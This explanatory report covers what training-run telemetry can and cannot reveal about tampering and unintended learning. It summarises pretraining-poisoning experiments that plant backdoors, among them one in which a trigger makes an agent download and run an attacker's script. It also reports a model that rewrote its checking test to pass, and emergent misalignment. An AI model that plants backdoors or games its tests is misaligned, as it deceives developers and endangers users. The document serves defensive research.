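# What training-run telemetry can and cannot reveal about tampering or unintended learning

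## What a training run records and what can go wrong in it

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until it does well on a large set of examples. A large language model has billions of weights, and training one can occupy thousands of processors for months, so nobody can inspect each adjustment. Developers instead log measurements during the run and save copies of the model at intervals. These records are the run's telemetry. Engineers collect it mostly to keep the run stable and to compare training setups, but it might also show that somebody has tampered with the data, code or weights, or that the model is learning a behavior nobody intended. How much it can show depends on what developers log at each step.

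### One step of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches it to predict each token from the ones before it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes this stage in unusually complete detail. It came with the logs, the data and 380 saved copies of six models, the largest of which has about 375 billion weights.

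One step of that model's pretraining goes as follows. The software draws a batch of 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens each, about 34 million tokens in all. The model assigns a probability to every token, and the loss is its average surprise at the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Near the end of pretraining the loss averaged 0.98, which is what a model would score if it gave every correct token a probability of about 38 percent. The software then computes the gradient g, which holds, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved a little. It shifts all the weights a small distance the other way:

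new weights = old weights − η · g

Here η is the learning rate, at most 0.00014 in this run. (The optimizer, AdamW, also rescales each weight's move using running averages of past gradients.) If the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, exceeds 1.0, the software shrinks the gradient to that size before updating the weights. This is called clipping. The software then logs the step's loss and the gradient norm from before clipping. The model went through 450,000 such steps. About every 250 steps, the software saved a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights. It later deleted most of these to save space, usually keeping one per 5,000 steps.

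Other teams log somewhat different quantities. *K2-V2* (2025), which covers an earlier model from the same institute, tracks loss spikes, gradient norms and the overall size of the weights. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) adds how much the loss varies from step to step and the size of each update relative to the weights. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) tracks training accuracy and how far the gradient rises above its noise. Each of these is a single number for a whole batch or model.

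Fine-tuning repeats the same step on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. It can be very short. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned models on 5,400 coding examples for 43 steps, in batches of 128, and computed the loss only on the answers.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. For one of the K2-Horizon specialists, trained on office work, each batch held 64 tasks with 32 attempts at each. A grader gives attempt i a reward rᵢ, and the software compares it with the other attempts at the same task:

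Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The update makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. When all attempts at a task earn the same reward, there is nothing to compare, so the software drops the task from the batch. Developers therefore need to log the reward as well as the loss. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 public training logs and found that those from reinforcement learning contained mostly reward curves. Developers may also log token entropy (how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens) and the mismatch between the probabilities computed by the training software and those computed by the separate software that generates the attempts. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found that,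 in a run with a deliberately injected distortion, this mismatch grew visibly while entropy and gradient norm still looked normal.

A rising reward is harder to interpret than a falling loss. The office-work specialist's reward rose from 58.9 to 80.2 percent, but that figure included penalties for malformed tool calls. Without the penalties, it rose from 69.3 to 80.3 percent, so about half of the apparent improvement came because the model stopped making formatting errors. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that similar movements in reward or entropy can have different causes, and that an odd curve does not establish which component is at fault.

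### Four signals and who can see them

Anyone looking for tampering or unintended learning has four kinds of evidence to draw on.

| Signal | What it measures | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and gradient curves | Averages over each batch | The run's log |
| Per-example scores | The loss or gradient of one training example | The training data and the model |
| Training data attribution | How much each example contributed to a given behavior | The data, the model and a sample of the behavior, called the query |
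| Checkpoint diff | What changed between two versions of a model | Both versions |

Loss curves are easy to record, but averaging can hide an unusual example. Suppose one of the 4,096 sequences in a K2-Horizon batch is so strange that its loss is 5 nats above normal. The batch average rises by 5/4,096, or about 0.0012 nats. *K2-Horizon* describes one spike, from 0.89 to 1.07, as about 15 times the usual fluctuation, which puts that fluctuation near 0.012 nats, roughly ten times the effect of the strange sequence. Scoring examples one at a time avoids this dilution. The software already computes each sequence's loss to get the average, but a log of batch averages doesn't keep the individual values.

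Attribution traces something the model did back to the training examples that influenced it. Influence functions, the best-known family of methods, estimate how the weights, and through them the behavior, would have shifted if a given example had counted slightly more or less in training. A checkpoint diff compares two versions of the model without using the training examples. It can compare their weights, their activations (the intermediate values a network computes on the way to an output) or the probabilities they give to the same text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of models, treats attribution and checkpoint diffing as separate fields with separate literatures.

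A laboratory can in principle use all four on its own runs, but outsiders usually have much less. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for finding backdoors in finished models, assumes that the auditor has the model but not the training data, perhaps because the attacker deleted it. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) likewise notes that methods for finding suspicious training examples require access to those examples. Even a paying customer may lack checkpoints for a closed model. Schreiber and Goldstein could check open models every five steps during fine-tuning, but had no such access for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

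### What there is to detect

Attackers cause some faults. Poisoning means deliberately placing harmful examples in the training data, often to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An outsider can attempt this by putting text on the web and waiting for a developer to collect it, which is the scenario in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). As few as 250 documents can be enough. Researchers measure the result by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 published defenses against backdoors, lists two other methods of attack, putting malicious code in the training software and changing the weights directly.

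Those two routes generally require inside access. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern who had allegedly "maliciously interfered" with the training of its models, as Fortune (2024) reported. Insurance Journal (2024), covering the company's lawsuit, reported that the intern had allegedly manipulated code and made unauthorized modifications. A grader in reinforcement learning is also code, so anyone who alters it changes what the model learns to do.

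Hardware can corrupt a run with no human involved. In silent data corruption, a defective chip returns a wrong result without raising an error. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, cite such disruptions every week or two during Google's training of its Gemini models, and six incidents at Meta in 54 days. They flipped chosen bits inside the matrix multiplications of a small model. For most bit positions, the loss stayed close to that of an identical run without faults, but the weights always ended up different. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) also reports that the weights drifted while the loss stayed similar.

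The remaining faults are things the model learns from a run that works as designed. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that follows training on a narrow task. Schreiber and Goldstein trained one copy of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 on secure code and another on insecure code, then asked both to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The copy trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship," while the copy trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. Only 2 of the 12 open models they tested showed the effect consistently, and it tended to appear late in the run.

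Reward hacking is earning a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in one file and could also edit a second file containing the test that checked their answer. One model learned to rewrite the test so that it always passed, and did so in 96 percent of its final answers. The logged reward climbed while the share of puzzles actually solved collapsed. The experimenters could see the collapse because they had built a task whose answer was easy to check and had kept that check out of training, but most real tasks have no such separate measure of success.

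In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs have no visible connection to the trait. For example, a "teacher" model told to love cats writes sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes everything else, and a "student" model trained on the numbers becomes more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced this on open models, but only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. That makes it a narrower worry than it first seemed, though earlier work found the effect reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose procedure is not public.

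Attacks and accidents are harder to tell apart in the data than these definitions suggest. Before its reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues' cheating model was trained on some 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, about 1.2 percent of which cheated. Nobody had planted the cheating solutions, but the telemetry would have been identical if a saboteur had. Even if a detector finds such solutions, establishing intent requires other evidence, such as records of who had access to the files.

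### Counting hits and false alarms

In an invented example, a detector scores every document in a collection of a million clean documents and 250 poisoned ones, and flags those that score above a threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Clean | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall, the share of poisoned documents that the detector catches, is 200 of 250, or 80 percent. The false positive rate, the share of harmless documents it flags, is 10,000 of a million, or 1 percent. But precision, the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, is only 200 of 10,200, or 2 percent, because poisoned documents are so rare. Someone checking the flagged documents by hand would read about fifty clean ones for every poisoned one.

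Lowering the threshold increases recall but also produces more false positives. ROC-AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the probability that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. ROC-AUC doesn't reflect how rare the bad items are. The detector in the table would ordinarily have a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 or better, yet its precision would still be 2 percent. Published results often report ROC-AUC alone, which leaves readers to account for how rare bad items are.

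A rule that flags a tiny share of updates can still raise many alarms in a normal run. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a comparison of small language models, marks an update whenever its gradient norm exceeds five times the median of the previous hundred updates. Across 32 runs, the rule marked 4,089 of 11,598,336 updates, or 0.035 percent. The paper uses the rule only to describe spikes. If it had been used as an alarm, it would have gone off about 128 times per run, although every run finished normally.

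### Before, during and after

What counts as good detection also depends on when it happens and what the searcher already knows. Screening looks for a fault that nobody has yet observed, usually in the data before training starts. False alarms do fairly little harm at this stage, since a developer could discard all 10,200 flagged documents in the example unread and lose 1 percent of the collection. Auditing a finished model before release is a similar search with less information. In *Localize-and-Detect*, the auditor has neither the poisoned examples nor an input known to trigger the behavior.

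A live alarm has to go off while the run can still be stopped, using only the log so far. Every half hour, the monitor in *K2-Horizon* checks the latest 35 minutes of training loss, with the sole aim of catching instability. If the loss exceeds 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and peaks above 1.2, the monitor restarts the run from a checkpoint saved before the trouble began. A false alarm can discard 250 steps, or about 8 billion tokens of training, plus any steps completed before the monitor's next check. Forecasting trouble is harder still. None of the methods Zhao and colleagues tested could reliably tell from the first fifth of a run whether it would later fail. AI agents have also begun to help monitor training runs, and Udinmwen (2026) reported OpenAI's estimate of their success rate in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

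Retrospective explanation is much easier because it starts from misbehavior that somebody has already seen. Using that behavior as a query, the searcher can rank the training examples and read only the top of the list, and can also compare checkpoints from before and after the change. This still depends on what the developer kept. With one checkpoint per 5,000 steps, comparing checkpoints of the largest K2-Horizon model can place a change only within a stretch of about 168 billion tokens. Retrospective explanation also cannot address misbehavior that hasn't surfaced. For example, nobody could trace the DeepSeek model's answer about a gun until someone had asked the model about betrayal.

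In Abad and colleagues' review, nearly 60 percent of the defenses work on the finished model, 33 percent act during training, and few clean the data before training.

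## What loss and gradient curves look like in real large runs

The loss in a large training run can jump even when nobody has interfered. Engineers then restart from an earlier checkpoint, and sometimes the loss jumps again at the same point. To find tampering in these curves, you first have to know how often this happens in ordinary runs. *K2-Horizon* provides an unusually full record because its logs include the parts of training that the team discarded.

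Researchers call these jumps loss spikes. They have linked the spikes to two causes that don't involve bad data or an attacker: high learning rates, and the optimizer's running averages, which can lag behind the current gradients.

### Measuring a spike

The loss falls over the course of a run and its noise level changes too, so a fixed cutoff would flag too much at the start or too little at the end. *K2-V2* introduced a measure that adapts to the recent past, and *K2-Horizon* applies it to all six models:

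z_t = (y_t − m_t) / (1.4826 · MAD_t)

Here y_t is the loss at step t, and m_t is the median loss over a trailing window as long as 1 percent of the run. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between each loss in the window and the rolling median at that loss's step. The factor 1.4826 scales the MAD to equal the standard deviation when the noise follows a bell curve. A z-score of 3 therefore means the loss is three typical fluctuations above its recent level. A score above 5 starts a spike episode, which ends once the score has stayed below 2 for three consecutive steps.

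In the one-step spike from 0.89 to 1.07, the usual fluctuation of 0.012 nats corresponds to a MAD of roughly 0.0081, so the score is 0.18 / (1.4826 × 0.0081) = 15. With the same baseline, an episode starts when the loss passes 0.95 and ends after three steps below about 0.914. During the spike, the probability that the model gave to a typical correct token fell from about 41 percent to 34 percent, and training then continued normally.

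The detector uses medians because extreme values barely change them. Late in the first phase of training the flagship model, which has 375 billion weights, the loss briefly reached about 18. If the detector had used the mean and standard deviation instead, that single value would have raised the standard deviation from 0.012 to about 0.37. The detector would then not have flagged any loss below about 2.8 for the next 2,100 steps, the length of its window in that phase.

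If the noise followed a bell curve, a z-score above 5 would occur about once in 3.5 million steps. The flagship had 154 episodes in the 450,000 steps that led to the final model. A threshold taken from a statistics textbook would therefore produce far more false alarms than expected.

### How often ordinary runs spike

When engineers resume a run from a checkpoint, the run repeats the steps after that checkpoint, and the original steps become a discarded branch. The table below separates episodes in the final history from those on discarded branches. A rollback is a return of more than 250 steps, the usual distance between checkpoints.

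| Model (weights) | Steps | Episodes in final history | Episodes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
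| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

In total, the final histories contain 977 episodes, or one every 5,600 steps, and the discarded branches contain another 339. An alarm triggered by every episode would have gone off more than 1,300 times in runs where nobody has reported an attack.

The four models in the middle of the table trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The 3.7-billion and 36-billion models saw identical batches at every step, yet one had 225 spike episodes and the other 30. The 7-billion and 32-billion models also shared their batches, and had 403 and 100. The data alone can't explain most of these spikes, since the same batches usually caused no spike in the other model. An investigator who treated each spike as a sign of a bad batch would mostly be reading text with nothing wrong in it.

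The discarded branches contain 69 percent of the flagship's phase-1 episodes and 35 percent of its phase-2 episodes. A developer who kept only the smooth final curve would have lost the record of most phase-1 episodes, including any evidence it contained about their cause.

Half of the episodes in the flagship's phase-1 history lasted four steps or fewer. The median episode peaked at a z-score of about 17, slightly above the spike worked out earlier, and the largest reached about 950.

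Spike timing in one run is also a poor guide to timing in another. In K2-V2's run, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40 percent of training, so a late spike would look suspicious by that standard. The smallest K2-Horizon model had 91 percent of its spikes in that period, but the other K2-Horizon runs had only 43 to 67 percent. *K2-Horizon* suggests that the learning rate explains the difference. The rate fell gradually for K2-V2 and the smallest K2-Horizon model, which made their later updates smaller, and stayed at its peak in the other runs. The team did not test this explanation by changing the schedule alone, but even as a guess it is a reason not to use a base rate from a run with a different schedule.

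Planned changes can move the loss more than a spike does. Between the flagship's two phases, the engineers switched to a new data mixture and reset the optimizer. The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of phase 1 and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of phase 2. That rise of 0.22 nats is larger than the spike with a z-score of 15. Someone reading the curve without a record of these changes could easily mistake the rise for an attack on the data.

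### Whether the gradient gives a warning

The *K2-Horizon* team modeled the chance that a spike begins at each step, given the gradient norm over the preceding steps, and controlled for how recently the run had spiked or restarted. Only the norm over the last ten steps clearly predicted a spike. Each one-standard-deviation rise in the logarithm of the norm over those steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. From 11 to 100 steps before a spike, the norm had no measurable additional predictive value. The team thinks the late rise may simply be the start of the spike, so it does not call the rise a warning.

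Even taken at face value, the gradient norm would make a poor alarm for spikes. Phase 1 had 267 spike episodes, counting both branches, over at least 210,000 steps, so the chance of a spike starting at any given step was at most about 1 in 800. A norm two standard deviations above normal would raise that chance to around 1 in 220, so more than 99 percent of the alarms would still be false. Large gradients were also common, with the norm exceeding the clipping threshold on about 1.5 percent of phase-1 steps, or more than 3,000 times.

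The gradient norm also has no stable normal level. It more often rises toward the end of training, but in *K2-V2* it started low, climbed until about the middle of the run and then fell. The team describes this pattern as unexplained. The overall size of the weights, which changes more slowly, was useful in that run. It stopped changing when the learning rate dropped below about 1 percent of its peak, which suggested that the model had stopped learning, so the team held the learning rate at that level for the rest of pretraining.

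### Rolling back, skipping and trying again

The flagship's automatic monitor is designed to ignore most of these spikes. It triggers a restart only after ten losses in a row above 0.97, with a peak above 1.2. A looser test, with five losses above 0.95 and one above 0.99, only sends engineers a message. The one-step spike to 1.07 would trigger neither. *K2-V2*, from which this design comes, explains that requiring several high losses filters out momentary noise, while requiring a higher peak filters out a loss that is slightly high but steady. Its team let narrow spikes pass because training often corrected itself, but rolled back wide ones, which had sometimes hurt the model's performance on later tasks.

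Because the thresholds are fixed loss values, they need retuning whenever the data changes. They suit phase 1, which ended with an average loss of 0.88. In phase 2 the average was still 0.98 at the end, so most ordinary steps would have been above the 0.97 threshold.

When the restart test fires, the software goes back to the last checkpoint before the trouble:

restart step = ⌊spike step / 250⌋ × 250

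Resuming from an earlier checkpoint often gets rid of a loss spike. At step 84,114 of phase 1, the loss began to climb from about 0.9 to 5.4, and it stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team resumed from step 82,001, and the loss did not spike on the second pass over the same steps. The restart discarded about 2,500 steps, or some 85 billion tokens of training.

A later spike was harder to get past. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped to the value of about 18 mentioned above, much worse than the 12.4 a model would score by giving equal probability to all 250,624 tokens in its vocabulary. The formula gives a restart at step 199,500, but from there the run spiked again in nearly the same place. Of ten resumes, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next four steps. Engineers then went back to step 196,000. That replay passed the trouble spot, and so did four later resumes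 from step 199,500, but new spikes appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. At the last of these, the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times and got through only after a rollback to step 200,000.

A bad batch, whether accidental or planted, is at best an incomplete explanation for the spike that kept returning at the same step, because the run crossed the same steps safely when replayed from step 196,000. It reached them in a different state that time, which points to the weights and the optimizer's running averages as at least part of the problem. The team reports no cause. They deliberately let the monitor keep retrying, because an engineer can tell from repeated failures at one step which checkpoint to examine.

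*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes how the Ling Team at Ant Group, which trained a model with 290 billion weights, tries to avoid rolling back to earlier checkpoints. When its software detects a spike, it skips the update and mixes the affected data at random into later batches. If the spike persists, the software lowers the learning rate for that step. The team attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and optimizer state, and sometimes to faulty hardware, so retrying the data makes sense. The drawback for security is that harmful text is retried too. Retrying could also serve as a test, since text that causes spikes in different batches is worth inspecting, but the Ling Team presents the method only as a way to keep training stable.

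The loss can also miss sudden changes in a model's test scores. When the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was 20,000 steps into the stage after pretraining, its score on a test of general knowledge had fallen by about 28 points and its score on grade-school math by about 15. The loss showed no spike, so only the tests revealed the drop. Both scores recovered by the next tested checkpoint. The model may not have lost any knowledge. *K2-V2* reports unstable scores on the same math test and attributes them partly to changes in how its model formatted answers, which caused scoring errors.

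Test scores can also help trace problems to the training data. The Ling Team found that odd results sometimes appeared after the model had trained on a certain stretch of text, typically because the text was flawed. The team now labels both its test questions and its training data by the ability they involve, so that when scores for one ability drop, it knows which part of the data to check.

### Faulty hardware as a stand-in for sabotage

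None of these logs contains a known attack, so they can't show what an attack would look like. They could still contain an undetected one, since most of the spikes have no established cause. The closest natural substitute, at least for tampering with the computation itself, is silent data corruption by a defective chip, because researchers can compare the corrupted run with a clean one. The substitute is imperfect because a saboteur, unlike a defective chip, would choose errors for their effect.

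Most hardware trouble is easy to notice. *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 428 reports of failed training jobs on a commercial cloud platform, where the average job used 941 processors. After training had started, 57.5 percent of the jobs crashed, and another 16.6 percent hung or slowed down. Hardware was the most common cause. Engineers had to read system logs in detail in 89.9 percent of cases, so the team built software that compares each machine's log with those of its neighbors. It ranked the faulty machine among its top five candidates 80 percent of the time. But each case began when a user noticed a problem, and silent data corruption gives users no sign of one. Meta recorded 466 failures of all kinds in the run that had the six incidents of silent data corruption, and those six include only the cases it caught.

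*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* examines hardware errors that go undetected. A cloud provider lent the researchers 15 machines that it had withdrawn from service because they computed wrong results. The researchers paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. Their software fixed the order of every calculation, and all the healthy machines produced exactly the same numbers, so any difference within a pair had to come from the faulty hardware.

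In one experiment they copied the healthy machine's weights onto the faulty one after every step. This kept errors from accumulating and let them measure how wrong a single gradient was:

relative error = ‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

Here g′ is the gradient from the faulty machine, g is the correct one, and the bars stand for overall size. The worst error on any machine was 5.1 percent. On a machine labeled Node 10, the worst error was 1 percent, although that machine got nearly 0.5 percent of the values in one part of the network wrong.

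The researchers then stopped correcting the weights and let the errors build up. The weights drifted during pretraining, but the loss curve on all 15 machines still matched the healthy one. Node 13 computed everything correctly for the first 450 steps, then its weights began to drift too, with no visible effect on the loss. Node 10's loss also matched the healthy machine's in later fine-tuning. These results are the clearest evidence that someone could alter a run's gradients without visibly changing its loss curve.

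Different weights do not necessarily make a worse model. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, to answer reading-comprehension questions, the model trained on the healthy machine reached 90.8 percent accuracy, and most of those trained on faulty machines came within a point of it. On the faulty machines that had made errors, the models' answers typically differed from the healthy machine's on about 5 percent of the questions. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 6.7 percent of the answers, so the accidental corruption usually mattered no more than the order of the data. Three machines had loss spikes during this task. Two recovered, but Node 6 spiked near the end and produced a model that got every question wrong.

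Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, found more lasting harm. They simulated defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 processor, recorded the resulting errors, and injected them into one of the 16 processors training a small language model. They did this in 7,664 complete pretraining runs, using models with 124 million and 355 million weights. Depending on the model and the number format, between 57 and 76 percent of the runs ended within 1 percent of the fault-free perplexity. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a 1 percent change in perplexity is a change of about 0.01 nats in the loss.) Faults that occurred on 1 percent of steps or fewer made no visible difference to the final perplexity.

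The loss curves of the damaged runs followed four patterns. In some runs the loss spiked and recovered, in others it spiked and kept getting worse, and in a third group it settled a little too high without spiking. In the last group, which Tyagi and colleagues call gradual drift, the loss curve was indistinguishable from that of a clean run, while the weights moved further and further from the clean run's weights. Models from this group scored lower than clean ones on two language tests, a decline the loss curve did not show. These were small models, and the faults in this group mostly affected the backward pass, the stage of a training step that computes the gradient.

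The study also measured how much a standard safeguard helps. Training software commonly checks whether the loss is "not a number," the result of an undefined calculation, and skips the update if it is. This check prevented many crashes, but it can't catch wrong values that are still finite. In one common number format, some runs finished with perplexity several times the normal value even with the check turned on.

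### Signs beyond the loss

Other measurements from inside the network can help detect corruption that the loss alone cannot identify. Altenbernd and colleagues tracked attention logits, the raw scores a language model uses to weight each earlier token when processing the current one. These normally change smoothly from step to step. When the researchers flipped certain bits in the calculation that produces them, the largest score jumped to between 3,000 and 3 × 10²⁰. They call such a jump a strong indicator of corruption. Their injected faults also caused spikes in the loss and the gradient norm, but ordinary training causes those too, so a spike in either is not enough to identify corruption.

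Attention logits cover only a small part of the computation, though. The researchers injected faults into 15 kinds of matrix calculation, and only one kind produced the leap. They ran this test on a model of 60 million weights for its first 1,000 steps. Whether the signal works as an alarm depends on how often a healthy model of several hundred billion weights shows similar leaps over months of training, which is not yet known.

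Their experiments showed that clipping can hide a severe fault. Clipping multiplies the gradient by the threshold divided by the gradient's norm. If a fault makes the norm infinite, that factor is zero and erases the whole gradient. The optimizer then updates the weights using only information stored from earlier gradients. In a run spread over thousands of processors, one faulty chip could in principle cancel all the others' work for that step.

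Altenbernd and colleagues therefore built a detector around the size of the weight updates. At each step it takes the typical update within each group of weights and keeps the largest, R. It raises an alarm when R changes between consecutive steps by more than

μ / (α · √ΔG)

where μ is the average change early in the run, α sets the sensitivity, and ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm before clipping. A bigger jump in the gradient lowers the bar for an alarm. The software then computes the same step again. Healthy hardware should reproduce the first result, so a different answer means that the first one was probably corrupt. This second calculation can separate a natural spike from a hardware error, which no loss curve can do.

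With faults about once every 100 steps, the 60-million-weight model ended at a loss of 3.61, compared with 3.50 without faults. With detection and recomputation, it ended at 3.50. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, the final loss was 3.26 without faults, 3.34 with faults, and 3.26 with faults plus detection and recomputation. The method added about 1 percent to the training time and raised no false alarms in the fault-free runs. But the test conditions favored the method, because the team chose faults with large effects and switched the fault off during recomputation. A real defective chip might make the same mistake twice.

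Repeating the work on a different machine avoids that problem. The study of the 15 faulty machines recommends this, after an attempt to catch errors with checksums inside the calculations proved unreliable. A spare machine would redo one worker's share of each step and compare the gradients. Google used something similar when it trained its Gemini models, and the same idea underlies proposals to verify a training run by re-running parts of it. This method checks only the arithmetic, so it would not detect a poisoned document in the data, which produces the same gradient on both machines.

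## Experiments that poison pretraining on purpose

Some researchers have poisoned pretraining runs themselves because the logs of ordinary runs contain no known attack. They know exactly how many poisoned documents they added and can measure their effect.

### 250 documents at every size

Older studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. That would make larger models safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to write more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough regardless of model size.

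The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual number of tokens. In each case, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They ran each of the resulting 24 setups with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

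The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and switched to random tokens after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behavior because they could measure it in a pretrained model without fine-tuning. They had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. When the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was already visibly degraded.

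The increase passed 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The attack worked even on the largest model, where they made up 0.00016 percent of the text, compared with 0.0035 percent for the smallest.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, published curves showing how the backdoor developed. With 250 poisoned documents, no model responded to the trigger during roughly the first 40 percent of training. The two largest models began to respond after training on about 100 to 125 of those documents. Even a developer who knew the trigger and tested every checkpoint with it would have found no sign of the backdoor during that early period.

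The paper doesn't report training loss or gradient norms. Its perplexity figures measure text the models generated, not the loss on training batches. So the study shows how little poison is enough, but not whether anyone watching the run could have noticed it.

### Spacing, timing and decay

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, an open family of models with published checkpoints and optimizer states. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through pretraining and continued training it on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German.

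The researchers varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10, 25 or 50 percent) and how often those batches appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step). The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, regardless of how much clean text came in between. Each poisoned example was somewhat less effective when its batch contained more of them. The researchers suspect that a model needs several separate updates to learn the behavior, but they did not test that directly.

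Earlier clean training did not protect the models either. The team poisoned Pythia checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into a run of 143,000, using the same learning rate each time. Four fully poisoned batches produced a high attack success rate at all three checkpoints.

The poisoned models looked normal on ordinary inputs. They did not switch language, and one that the team tested on eight standard benchmarks scored within a point of the clean model on all of them. Some models also switched to German after phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly removed that mistake, while the backdoor faded slowly. A backdoor planted early may therefore be harder to find by accident by the end of the run.

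Backdoors faded at different speeds when the researchers continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. After five fully poisoned batches, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop took longer than the one before. Three other mixtures of poison had all reached nearly 100 percent success, but the researchers found no clear rule for how quickly each lost it.

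Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in Pythia, but the researchers knew which behavior they had planted and chose the data to train against it. A developer who doesn't know a backdoor exists can't choose fine-tuning data that way.

The attack's success also depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples when they were introduced during fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the German backdoor, with more than 80 percent success, from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

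### A backdoor that runs commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by researchers at UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, tests a more dangerous behavior. The team built agents that carry out a user's requests by writing terminal commands. The backdoor made an agent issue a command to download and run a script from the attacker's server.

The researchers pretrained models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poison. They then trained each model on clean data with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as a real developer would. The most effective trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, which a user's request might contain.

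| Weights | Prompts where at least one of 32 attempts issued the command | Share of single attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The 92.7 percent figure is the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts. This measure is reasonable if many people use the agent, but the largest model issued the command in only about half of single attempts. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the same model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5 percent of prompts, and in 1.8 percent of single attempts.

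Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3. Without the trigger, the finished agents issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts. Even when tested with the right trigger, a pretrained checkpoint can seem almost free of a backdoor that later appears after clean fine-tuning. At the end of pretraining, the three 4-billion-weight models responded to the file-path trigger on between 1.3 and 85 percent of prompts. After clean fine-tuning taught them the format of a conversation, all three responded on more than 83 percent.

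This paper doesn't report training loss either. Its batches held about 786,000 tokens, of which an average of about 790 were poison. Nearly every batch contained poison from the start of training to the end, so a spike detector would have no sudden change to detect.

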